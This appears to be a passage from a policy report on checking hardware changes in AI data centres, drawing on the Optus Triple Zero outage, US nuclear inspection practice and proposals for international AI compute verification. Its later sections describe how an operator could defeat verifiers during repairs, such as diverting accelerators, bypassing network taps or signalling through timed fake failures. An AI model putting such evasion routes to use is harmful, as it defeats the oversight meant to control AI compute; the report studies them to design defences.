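The Optus board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive. A trade newsletter's account of the review, carried in TelSoc's *News and Events*, traces the error to an Optus engineer who decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution. None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolation. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion, although a newer procedure had been used at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three peer reviewers missed the omission. Nokia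 also classed the change as having "no impact", so there was no deeper engineering review.

The first alert came within minutes of the work starting, and Nokia attributed it to the planned change. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed call failures rising, but the engineers missed this. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in particular states.

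Five customers rang Optus to report that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the staff who answered followed a script and did not pass the reports on. Optus made test calls only after an ambulance service contacted it at 13:31, so it took more than 13 hours to discover that the change needed to be reversed. It told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 14:20, and service returned within minutes.

Soon after the outage, Optus's chief executive gave a different account of the checks. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that he said the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the change, although it did not specifically monitor emergency calls. The review is probably more reliable because it came three months later. On either account, the most useful test was an emergency call from an affected area immediately after the gateway was locked.

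Test calls to Triple Zero are hard to arrange because telephone companies must, under Australian rules, minimise calls to the service that are not genuine. Optus would have needed an agreed way to place them. Data centre operators have a similar problem with fire alarms, and should agree a test method with the fire service before the work begins.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises the review for blaming carelessness without asking why each decision had made sense at the time. It notes that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed. iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* reports that Optus's chief executive called the failure to divert traffic a deviation from established processes. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the document that Nokia chose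 left out a step from the usual order of work, so checking the work against that document would have found nothing wrong.

The blog is also right that alerts are often ambiguous during planned work. An operator can reduce the ambiguity by listing beforehand which alerts the job will cause and how long they should last. Staff can then ignore the listed alerts and stop work for any other. At Optus, writing even a short list would have required someone to decide whether calls should fail during a firewall upgrade.

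An earlier change may have made the outage worse. To fix a problem with one model of phone, Optus had reduced how long phones keep trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10. The review found that the shorter limit appeared to have made phones less likely to connect through another network. A failover test with several kinds of phone might have revealed this before the outage. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

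In July 2026 the Australian telecoms regulator, ACMA, took Optus's mobile subsidiary to court, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is 250,000 Australian dollars for each contravention.

### Checking by someone who did not do the work

Three people reviewed Nokia's procedure, and all three missed the error. If each reviewer independently missed one error in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But reviewers who read the same document and make the same assumption tend to miss the same errors, so a fourth would probably add little.

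The checker should work from the approved configuration and the list of affected protections, without using the technician's notes. Writing down the serial number from the label before looking up the expected one also helps, because people tend to see the number they expect. The checker needs the authority to refuse a return to service, and should preferably not report to the manager waiting for the equipment.

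Microsoft's arrangement has some of this independence, since Azure repairs the hardware and a separate platform tests the node. Software can also do much of the checking after routine swaps, as long as the technician cannot change the expected values. If the test is wrong, the software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so someone should occasionally introduce a known fault, such as an unapproved firmware version on a spare node, and confirm that the software catches it.

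A person could still check every repair. At 20 minutes each, 8 to 21 repairs a day would take about three to seven hours, or roughly one employee's shift at most. A site that works around the clock would also need a checker at night.

### A return-to-service record for a firewall

The record below covers the fictional firewall replacement that was screened earlier as a top-category change. The firewall separates a test environment from four other networks. As the approval required, the live link stayed disconnected during the first five tests, which used test machines on both sides of the firewall.

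| Test | Expected result | Observed result | Tester | Approver | Rollback condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted traffic | Test machine reaches the approved software store | Connected | Network engineer who did not install the firewall | Head of security | Still no connection after one hour |
| Configuration | Firmware and rules match the approved hashes | Both matched | Security analyst | Independent reviewer | Any unexplained difference |
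| Forbidden traffic | All 16 connections fail | First run: 2 connected. Second run: all 16 failed | Security analyst | Head of security and independent reviewer | Any forbidden connection after a second correction |
| Alarm | Control room receives an alert within one minute of a blocked attempt | Received after 20 seconds | Security analyst and control room operator | Head of security | No alert, or an alert that names the wrong device |
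| Loss of power | All traffic stops | All traffic stopped | Network engineer who did not install the firewall | Independent reviewer | Any traffic passes |
| First 24 hours of live use | No alerts except those listed beforehand | Not yet complete | Control room | Head of security | Any other alert without an explanation within 15 minutes |

In the first run of the forbidden-traffic test, two connections succeeded because the rules file staff had loaded covered only one version of the internet protocol. The configuration test had passed because the approved hash was calculated from the same incomplete file. The independent reviewer approved a corrected file and a new hash, and staff then repeated every test, since a new rule can break something that worked before. The failed run stays in the record to show why the approved hash changed.

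The power test has the opposite aim from a failover test on a node. If this firewall fails, the operator wants it to block all traffic, even though that interrupts work in the test environment. It would be dangerous for an Optus gateway to block emergency calls when it failed, so testers have to base the expected result on the equipment's purpose.

To roll back, staff first disconnect the live link, which anyone on shift may do without asking permission. They can then reinstall the old firewall, but it must pass the same tests before they reconnect the link. Staff may not join the cables directly, however urgently the test environment is needed. Approval is provisional for the first 24 hours of live use, and staff keep the old firewall on site with its rules intact during that time.

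## How regulators inspect modifications

The operator's own staff wrote the firewall's return-to-service record, so a regulator who relied on it alone would be trusting the organisation it is supposed to check. Regulators therefore send inspectors, but never enough to watch every job. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examines a few jobs closely at each plant and relies on the plant's own checks for the rest. In 2026 it cut the hours its inspectors spend on this work by more than a third. AI clusters have no comparable inspectorate. Public bodies with some power over AI companies would mostly learn of a hardware change through documents, if at all.

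### Inspectors and their samples

An American nuclear plant typically has two resident inspectors (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, CNN). These NRC employees are stationed at the site, where they follow equipment problems and planned jobs from day to day and use what they learn to decide what to inspect formally. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

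The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, sets the minimum inspection that every plant receives. The NRC calls the programme "indicative and not diagnostic". Inspectors look for signs that an operator is performing badly, and if the signs are serious, a separate inspection examines the causes.

The table below gives the minimum for a site with one reactor. The figures come from four 2026 NRC documents: *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments*, *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control*, *Equipment Alignment*, and *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection*.

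| What inspectors examine | Minimum | Planned hours |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary or permanent modifications | 2 a year | Part of the 87 to 113 below |
| Decisions that faulty equipment can still do its job | 13 a year | 87 to 113, including modifications |
| Assessments of maintenance risk | 10 a year | 65 to 115 |
| Walkdowns of part of a system | 8 a year | 7 each |
| Walkdown of a complete system | 1 a year | 72 to 88 for all nine walkdowns |
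| Engineering work, by a visiting team | Once every three years | 175 to 210 |

Inspectors choose most of these samples by risk. When a plant takes one pump out for repair, for example, the resident inspector learns most by checking the pump that the plant now depends on. If the only new temporary modifications are trivial, inspectors should wait for a more important one.

Inspectors deliberately pick risky modifications to examine. This is a good use of scarce time, but it means the results cannot be used to estimate how often a plant makes mistakes. If inspectors find a fault in one of the two modifications they examine, that does not mean half of all the plant's modifications are faulty.

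### What inspectors look for

For each modification they sample, inspectors check whether the changed equipment can still perform its safety function. They also consider the systems connected to it and check that any compensatory measures are in place and working. The plant's drawings, procedures and equipment tags should match the change, and the operator should have tested it adequately after installation. The operator's own reviewers should already have checked much the same things.

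Screening decisions get less attention, though a wrong one under 10 CFR 50.59 can keep a change from ever reaching the regulator. Before the engineering inspection held every three years, the team can request lists of all screening decisions from the past four years, all modifications completed in that time, and all temporary modifications still in place. The list of screening decisions is the most revealing because it includes changes the plant judged too minor to evaluate fully.

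The NRC allows about five hours to review one screening or evaluation, and 8 to 40 hours for a modification. It also gives five sample plans for a 175-hour inspection. Three set aside five hours for screening decisions, and the other two list none. Teams may plan differently, but a visiting team could easily examine only one of a plant's screening decisions in three years.

On a walkdown, an inspector walks through a system and checks its valve and switch positions against the approved arrangement. NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026), an inspection report on a plant in New Hampshire, records a walkdown of the emergency feedwater system on 9 September, after a test involving two of its valves. A walkdown after testing could have found the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

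From 14 to 20 September, Seabrook had emergency diesel generator A out of service for planned work. That week, the inspectors walked down generator B and the supplementary power supply, and checked how the plant was managing the extra risk from the work. These checks counted towards two different rows of the table, although they related to the same job.

Inspectors also watch tests, which can reveal what a completed form leaves out. A form may record that a generator started in ten seconds, but an observer would also see whether the crew had adjusted it first. If they had, the test would not show whether the generator would have started without the adjustment.

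### A finding at Seabrook and a dispute at V.C. Summer

The Seabrook report, dated 2 November 2026, includes three findings, two of them about upkeep. One of these concerns a 405-kilowatt portable generator, part of the equipment that American plants keep for events more extreme than they were designed to withstand. Inspectors found that the generator could not reliably supply power because pins in its wiring harness, a bundle of cables with connectors, had degraded. The plant violated 10 CFR 50.155(c)(1) by not keeping the equipment ready to respond to such events.

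The NRC grades findings by colour, from green (the lowest) through white and yellow to red. It rated the generator finding green, meaning very low safety significance, and treated it as a non-cited violation, which records a less serious violation without a formal notice. Violations below this level are called minor and usually stay out of inspection reports, but the operator must still correct them, according to the NRC.

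The NRC opened and closed the generator violation in the same report. It can close such violations once the plant has entered them into its corrective action programme, the system a plant uses to track and fix its own problems. Closure therefore leaves the repair mainly to the plant and does not mean an inspector has watched the generator run with a new harness. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, gives a minimum of seven issues a year that inspectors must follow up in depth at each site, which may or may not include the generator.

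The other upkeep finding at Seabrook was also Green. Plant staff knew that the spray pipes in the emergency cooling tower were corroding, but did not complete repairs or preventive maintenance in time, and the corrosion went through the pipe wall in places. The NRC classed the finding as self-revealed, meaning that the problem became apparent without an inspector looking for it.

A higher grade brings more inspection, so operators sometimes contest it. The American Nuclear Society article *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* describes a case at a South Carolina plant. Since 2017, the operator, a Dominion subsidiary, had failed to plan or carry out preventive maintenance under written procedures on a linkage that helps control an emergency feedwater pump. The operator argued in May 2026 that the finding should be Green, but the NRC kept it at White.

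In March, the NRC had already sent the plant a notice of violation for another White finding, for failing to maintain the same pump as the plant's technical specifications required (NRC, *2026 Reactor Actions*, 2026). The NRC placed V.C. Summer and four other reactors, out of 95, in the second of its five performance categories for 2025 (Davies, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*, 2026). Reactors in that category receive additional inspection.

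The inspection that led to the V.C. Summer finding started in November 2025, about eight years after the plant began neglecting the maintenance. An annual sample can easily miss a task that nobody does, because a skipped task leaves no permit or test record to select. To find skipped tasks, inspectors have to start from a list of what the plant should have done.

Operators have some reason to look for such gaps themselves. Under NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), if a plant identifies a White finding itself, inspectors follow it up as one of their routine yearly samples. A similar rule for AI clusters would encourage operators to report a missing serial number before an inspector found it, although they might also report harmless errors early to look cooperative.

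### The broken battery connection at Dresden

The NRC sends a team outside its normal inspection programme when a fault is serious enough. Whether or not the operator was to blame, it bases that decision on a set of criteria and an estimate of how much closer the event brought the plant to core damage.

In October 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a special inspection at Dresden, a two-unit nuclear plant in Illinois. Hale's *Special Inspection Ordered for IL Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that staff had found a corroded battery connection, which broke during maintenance. The battery belongs to a backup power system for equipment that safely shuts down the reactor. The NRC said the fault had not affected public health or safety. It sent a team because routine checks by the operator, Constellation Energy, had not found the damage, and because other plants had had similar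 battery problems.

Two inspectors were to establish how the damage happened, whether routine checks should have caught it and whether other plants could have the same fault. The NRC had no results when it announced the inspection, but it promised a public report. The checks may have been done properly but measured the wrong thing, so until the inspectors establish the cause, it would be wrong to assume that anyone skipped one.

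The second possibility matters for data centres, which also depend on backup batteries. A battery can show a normal voltage at rest even if a corroded connection would fail under a heavy current. An inspector who looked only at the voltage readings would find nothing wrong. Inspectors should therefore ask what faults each routine check could detect, as well as whether staff did it on time.

### Workers who are afraid to report problems

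Inspectors see far fewer jobs than the technicians who do them. A technician may know that a colleague signed for a test that never happened, but the paperwork would look perfect to an inspector.

In 2026, the NRC sent a "chilling effect letter" to Holtec, the company restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, after an inspection found a "Chilled Work Environment" (NRC, 2026). The term means a workplace where people hesitate to raise safety concerns because they fear retaliation.

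When workers are afraid to report faults, the NRC loses some tips, but the greater harm is that the plant's corrective action records become less complete. The NRC uses these records to choose what to inspect, and partly relies on them when it closes violations. Shorter records make the plant look better, and an inspector cannot tell from the number of reports alone whether a plant has few problems or staff who are afraid to report them.

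During some of the work to restart Palisades, unreported problems could also have harmed the workers themselves. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an inspection report from August, includes two Green findings on radiation protection. The operator had not followed its protection programme for work with high levels of alpha contamination, and had not assessed the internal radiation doses of several people in areas with elevated airborne radioactivity. Workers may well be the first to notice such lapses, though the findings do not show that anyone was afraid to speak up.

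NRC inspectors from the regional offices must read any open allegations about an area before they inspect it. The NRC added this requirement in 2008 after studying a case of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant. A regulator of AI clusters would need a similar way to receive allegations confidentially, from contractors as well as employees. A vendor's technician who reports an unrecorded network card risks losing her employer a customer, so barring the cluster operator from dismissing people who report problems would not be enough.

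### Fewer inspection hours

Nilsen reported that NRC officials were proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. The proposed cuts were 56 per cent for emergency preparedness, 48 per cent for security, 38 per cent for radiation protection and 30 per cent for reactor safety. Officials told CNN that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors.

The NRC's commissioners approved the main changes on 25 March 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026) and made their decision on security inspections on 3 April (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers*, 2026). NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in inspections at 38 per cent, including changes made in 2025 and security changes that were then still proposals. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026),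 by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives about 38 per cent for safety inspections and 50 per cent for security inspections. The two accounts cannot both describe the same total, but on either one the NRC adopted most of what its officials had proposed.

The NRC has kept a minimum number of modifications that inspectors must sample. The minimum was three a year at each site from January 2020, as the NRC's *Plant Modifications* (2019) shows, and fell to two in 2023. In May 2026 the NRC moved those two samples into the procedure for judging whether faulty equipment can still do its job, but added no hours to that procedure.

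Engineering reviews were cut more. Obadina and Siwy report that the commissioners ordered a 175-hour team inspection every three years rather than annually, which reduces the average to about 58 hours a year. The commissioners kept a regular team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but with two inspectors instead of four. At nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC now inspects modifications every two years instead of every year, under its *Change Notice 26-020* (2026).

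The NRC argues that plants have become safer since the present oversight system began in 2000, so inspectors can concentrate on fewer areas. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size our oversight program" (quoted in ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). Another official, Jeremy Groom, told staff that inspectors spend a lot of time on security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, where they find few problems. In *Accelerating NRC Reform*, the industry group NEI similarly argues that modern oversight would improve safety by directing effort towards the most significant risks.

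Critics quoted by Nilsen worried about independence as well as inspection hours. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, said that President Trump's executive orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where plant self-inspections overlooked safety problems. An unnamed NRC employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but said that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to reductions in themselves but wanted the NRC to evaluate whether it had made the right ones.

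In NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019), a reviewer noted that findings were a small fraction of the modifications inspected. This is weaker evidence for cutting inspections than it seems. Plants may modify their equipment carefully whether or not they expect an inspector, they may be careful because they expect one, or inspectors may miss faults. Only the first explanation clearly supports fewer inspections. Trying the cuts at some plants first and comparing the results would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

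The NRC also relies more on what plants report about themselves. It says that since September 2026 inspectors have not had to check samples of the performance figures that plants submit, though they still may. The programme requires less inspection in areas where those figures are thought to measure performance well, so an inaccurate figure could both hide a problem and divert inspectors from it. Resident inspectors could partly make up for this, but seven of their offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, which the NRC says was an improvement on earlier years. The new programme has been in force only since July, too short a time to show any effect on safety.

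### Public powers over AI facilities

An AI cluster is subject to ordinary workplace and fire laws, so a public inspector may have grounds to examine its lockout procedures or battery rooms. Those laws do not cover whether a new network card matches the operator's record. Some newer measures aimed at AI companies come closer to covering this.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, from August 2026, demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models through technical access, which can include source code. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must also protect the physical infrastructure their models run on. The Commission could therefore reasonably ask such a provider how it controls repairs, and might obtain its change records. But the articles on information requests and model evaluations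 do not expressly give officials a right to enter a data centre and open a rack.

Illinois's planned audits from 2028 and California's law on auditors may not provide a check on hardware changes. An auditor could assess compliance with a developer's published safety policy without seeing any hardware, whereas an audit of physical security could include repair records and a visit to the racks. An audit law should count as a check on hardware changes only if it requires a physical security audit of this kind, or at least gives the auditor access to the equipment when the evidence calls for it.

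The accord that US technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It gives no regulator a legal right to inspect a repair, although a company could let an outside auditor inspect one.

American export controls have come closest to dealing with hardware directly. The Commerce Department can approve a company as a validated end user, which lets it receive controlled chips for its data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2025 BIS, the department's export-control agency, published detailed conditions for this status. Companies would have to report the number and type of advanced chips at each facility twice a year, and account for chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. They would also need ways to detect and defeat tampering, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of records and facilities.

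Under those conditions, a failed accelerator would appear in the next report, possibly almost six months later. A misplaced cable would not be reported, but an outside organisation might find it during a separately required annual assessment against NIST's security controls, which include rules on configuration and maintenance.

These conditions are a useful model but not settled law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule containing them and would not enforce it in the meantime. The older validated end user programme, which the rule had expanded, also requires companies to allow on-site compliance reviews. A validated end user therefore has to check the terms of its authorisation to learn what reviewers may see.

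### Approval, notification and later inspection

A regulator can approve a change before work starts, require notice of it, or inspect the result afterwards. The table illustrates how these options could apply to a cluster, though no regulator uses this scheme.

| Method | What the regulator can do | Main weakness | Suitable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before work | Refuse the change or set conditions | Slow, and covers the plan rather than the work | Joining two isolated networks; replacing the firewall around a test environment |
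| Notification | Ask questions or send someone to watch | Little use if nobody reads the notices | New firmware for every network card; a planned loss of backup power |
| Inspection afterwards | Check the equipment and order corrections | Harm may already have occurred, and evidence may be gone | Swaps of accelerators, drives and network cards |

Approval suits rare changes whose consequences are hard to reverse. If a new connection exposes a model's weights and someone copies them, ordering the operator to remove the cable will not undo the copying. The regulator also needs to know that workers followed the approved plan. For the most serious changes, it could require workers to pause before making the live connection, as Britain's nuclear regulator can for large jobs, and send an inspector to watch the final test.

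Approving daily replacements one by one would take too much time. If each approval took the five hours that the NRC allows for a screening decision, 3,000 repairs a year would take 15,000 hours. That is about eight times the 1,900 hours that an NRC spokesperson gave as the average for annual inspections since 2018. The regulator could instead approve the operator's rules for routine swaps, including the daily cap and the conditions for withdrawing permission, and then inspect a sample of the swaps.

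A random sample would also let the regulator estimate how often the operator makes mistakes, which the NRC's risk-based samples cannot do. If one repair in a hundred has a wrong entry in the record, an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen repairs has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours a year. But if only one of the 3,000 jobs involved a deliberate alteration, the same sample would have only a 10 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore spend some additional time on jobs they choose by risk, such as repairs beside a network tap.

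Later inspection works only if the evidence survives. Operators have good reason to destroy failed drives quickly, but an inspector cannot check a serial number against a shredded drive. One solution is to hold removed parts in a locked store for a week, so the regulator can pick some to examine before the operator destroys or returns the rest. With 8 to 21 repairs a day and one part from each, the store would hold about 56 to 147 parts. The drives among them would still contain data, so the store would need strong protection.

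Notification suits changes that are too common for individual approval but could affect many machines or weaken a shared protection. On a larger scale, the BIS conditions required certain companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. For a firmware update, a few days' notice might give the regulator enough time to ask for test results or watch the first 20 nodes. In an emergency, the notice could follow the repair.

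Notices can also burden the regulator without improving oversight. If an operator reports every swap, the regulator will receive 8 to 21 notices a day and soon stop reading them. The operator could then truthfully claim to have reported a dangerous change, even though nobody at the regulator had read the notice. Limiting notices to changes that affect a listed protection would keep the number manageable, but the operator would decide which changes qualify. To check those decisions, the regulator would need to include some unreported changes in its random sample.

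## Verifying changes for a party that does not trust the operator

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they train AI models, and each sends verifiers to the other's data centres. An operator's own government might order it to cheat, so verifiers cannot treat its records and test results as proof. The verifiers have only the rights the agreement gives them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive the other side.

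Repairs are useful cover for cheating because they give people a reason to open equipment, carry parts out and interrupt monitoring. For example, an operator could report working accelerators as failed and send them to a secret site. Diverting one accelerator during each of 3,000 repairs a year would supply that site with 3,000 accelerators annually. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale. A technician could also add a cable that bypasses the verifier's network tap, or replace the tap with an altered one that ignores some of the traffic.

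### How nuclear inspectors keep track of changes

The IAEA runs safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreements, a state has to describe the design of each nuclear facility. Inspectors compare the description with the building, and they continue this design information verification after the facility opens. If the operator plans a modification that matters for safeguards, such as a new route by which material could leave, the state has to report it early enough for the IAEA to adjust its inspections. The verifier of a compute cluster would similarly need its own checked copy of the configuration record, including every cable that leaves the building.

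Between visits, inspectors rely on container seals and on cameras that record the places where material could move. These provide continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken basis for believing that nothing has changed since the last inspection. As long as it lasts, inspectors can check the seals and footage instead of measuring everything again. But a gap can be permanent. Iran removed IAEA cameras in June 2022, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the country's centrifuge production.

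Seals are harder to use in a compute cluster than on a container of spent fuel, because the container can stay shut for years, while technicians in a large cluster may open 8 to 21 nodes a day. After a gap in monitoring, nuclear inspectors can also often weigh and measure the material again. Recounting accelerators after a gap would show whether any were missing, but not what they had calculated in the meantime.

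Seals are also imperfect. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War designs, though they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident assurance like the IAEA's, and not for hardware that nobody can ever tamper with. This is a reasonable aim if the cheating state wants to stay in the agreement and avoid exposure. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for such an opponent, who is deterred when

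chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

### What each method does during a repair

Researchers have proposed several ways to check AI hardware, most of them designed for normal operation. The table compares how each could help during a repair.

| Method | What it does during a repair | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Portal monitoring and chip counts | Checks parts entering or leaving against the declared job | Changes made inside the building |
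| Seals and cameras | Show which rack someone opened, and when | Work hidden by the technician's body; a skilfully copied seal |
| Sampled inspection at a neutral site | Tests whether removed chips are really faulty and new ones genuine | Chips outside the sample; very small alterations |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | Erase the keys of any unit that someone opens | Attackers who can defeat the sensors |
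| Network taps | Record traffic before and after the work, and reveal when recording stopped | Traffic on untapped links or during the gap |

Portal monitoring means controlling every exit from a site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) cites the treaty as an agreement that new verification methods helped make possible. An accelerator fits in a rucksack, so the guards at a data centre would have to screen people and rubbish as well as lorries.

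The verifier can then keep a running count:

chips inside = chips at the last count + chips delivered − chips removed

The verifier also has to match serial numbers, as with the daily count of removed parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an international body could keep a register of all powerful AI chips. A verifier at the portal could check each serial number against this register. A chip removed as faulty should stay on the register until both sides have seen it destroyed, because otherwise it could go back into service elsewhere.

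A laboratory that neither side controls could examine a sample of chips from repairs. The easiest check would be to power up a chip that the operator had reported dead. Showing that a new chip contains nothing harmful is much harder. Petrie and colleagues propose taking some components apart to check that they match the manufacturer's design. But Cankaya cites research in which an attacker changed only the chemical doping of the silicon, without adding circuitry, and the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Inspection at such a laboratory is therefore better at catching false reports of failure than at certifying replacements.

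### The repair gap in sealed enclosures

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design places one or more accelerators in a secure enclosure with a small processor that monitors how they are used and can sign claims about it. If sensors detect tampering, they erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. The operator could also choose, or have to accept, a version that permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

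Erasing the key is useful because the accelerator can no longer produce a valid signature, even if no inspector saw anyone open it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator could send frequent "all OK" signals, so that the verifier would investigate any accelerator that stopped sending them. But an honest technician who opens the enclosure to replace a faulty part would trigger the same response as a spy would.

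For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen. Each enclosure would hold spare accelerators, so the system could keep working after a few had failed. Working around failures is easier in a rack where accelerators connect through central switches, like NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

A rough calculation shows how many spares this might take. Suppose each accelerator has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing permanently each month, which is an eighth of the average crash rate for IBM's eight-accelerator hosts. This is probably pessimistic, because a restart fixes some crashes. Over four years, an enclosure with 72 accelerators would lose about nine:

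72 × 0.0025 × 48 months ≈ 8.6

Nine spares would add about 12 per cent to the number of accelerators. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Spares also don't help if a shared power supply fails or a coolant pipe leaks inside the enclosure.

A smaller enclosure around each accelerator would avoid some of this, since staff could replace the whole unit without opening it, but the new unit would have a different key. In the flexHEG scheme for forming a cluster, each unit can look up the others' public keys in a list before sending them data, so someone has to replace the old key with the new one. If the operator could do this alone, it could add a unit that the verifier had never examined.

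The design does not yet include a procedure for repairing enclosed hardware. Petrie and Aarne leave maintenance procedures to a future project, which they suggest should include access rules to stop people from disguising tampering as maintenance. They also list two uncertainties to investigate: how often maintenance is needed and how far operators could reduce it. A workable procedure would have to specify who may open an enclosure, who issues its new key and what tests the repaired unit must pass. Even then, the enclosure could not be the only safeguard, because Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

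### Network taps that both sides can check

A verifier's tap creates a problem for the operator, because a device that sees all the traffic could steal it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap that neither side has to trust completely:

1. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets that enters or leaves the data centre. It sends only these hashes to the verifier.
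2. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends.
3. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has not sent anything extra in the data.
4. Equipment controlled by the operator sends the hashes on at controlled times, so the tap cannot signal to the verifier through its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment confirm that the hashes are unchanged.
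5. The operator stores the traffic. The verifier can later choose some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data for checking in a secure facility. Altered data would not match.

These hashes also help detect interference during a repair. Cankaya points out that an operator that disables the verifier's device also has to forge plausible output from it, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped.

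An operator could also use repairs to send hidden messages, by faking a hardware failure at a chosen moment to signal the result of a secret calculation to someone outside. Based on failures during Meta's Llama 3 training, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 failures a day. Each could convey up to 13 bits, depending on when it cut off a response, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is enough to send a short answer but not a 1-terabyte model, which has 8 trillion bits. Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious failure rates. A verifier could also check whether each reported failure led to a real repair.

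### Aarne and Cankaya on what to trust

Aarne proposes combining attestation across a whole data centre with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and entry controls that they could verify. After a repair, the new node would sign a report of its identity and firmware, while the cameras and entry records would show who had installed it. Aarne argues that customers and regulators have their own reasons to want such a system, which would help pay for it. Much of the checking could be automatic, which matters because repairs are so frequent.

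Cankaya accepts seals and chip keys as extra layers but would not rely on them alone. He assumes neither state can fully trust a chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. He would therefore continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, including during maintenance. He would also watch the perimeter and the verifier's tap cables, and randomly inspect the seals and the taps' optical parts. Much of this depends on cameras and guards, and a large site might need many of both.

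Aarne also wants physical security, and the two positions differ mainly on how much a verifier should trust a valid signature from hardware that a rival state has held. If the verifier is a customer or a domestic regulator, Aarne's approach is probably enough. But a hostile state could steal keys from a manufacturer, and Cankaya notes that it could also practise attacks in secret on copies of the equipment.

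Repairs strengthen Cankaya's case. The technician has permission to break the seal, and the new chip is supposed to have a different key, so neither change looks suspicious. During a repair, a reliable record of what the technician touched is therefore more useful than the seal or the key. Watching the technician would not reveal an alteration made before the part arrived, so the procedures below also include checks on the part's identity.

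### Replacing a failed node

The following procedure combines the nuclear precedents and the AI proposals. No treaty or published proposal sets it out in this form. It assumes the verifier has two inspectors on site, cameras on the racks and a checked copy of the configuration record.

1. **Notice.** The operator tells the inspectors which node has failed and gives the serial numbers of the parts it plans to remove and install. It keeps the node switched off while they come to the rack.
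2. **Isolation.** Staff disconnect the node's network cables, erase its keys and lock away its drives. The inspectors confirm that nothing is still connected.
3. **Witnessed opening.** The inspectors compare the seal with an earlier photograph before anyone breaks it. Covers hide the neighbouring racks while they watch the work.
4. **Identity checks.** Both sides read the serial numbers on the old and new parts and compare them with the record and the chip register. The new node signs a report that includes a random number chosen by the inspectors.
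5. **Custody of old parts.** Both sides put their own lock on the store for removed parts. The parts stay there until the verifier has decided whether to examine them.
6. **Memory check.** The inspectors fill the new node's memory with random data and ask for samples of it. If the node returns them correctly and quickly, it has little room left for hidden data.
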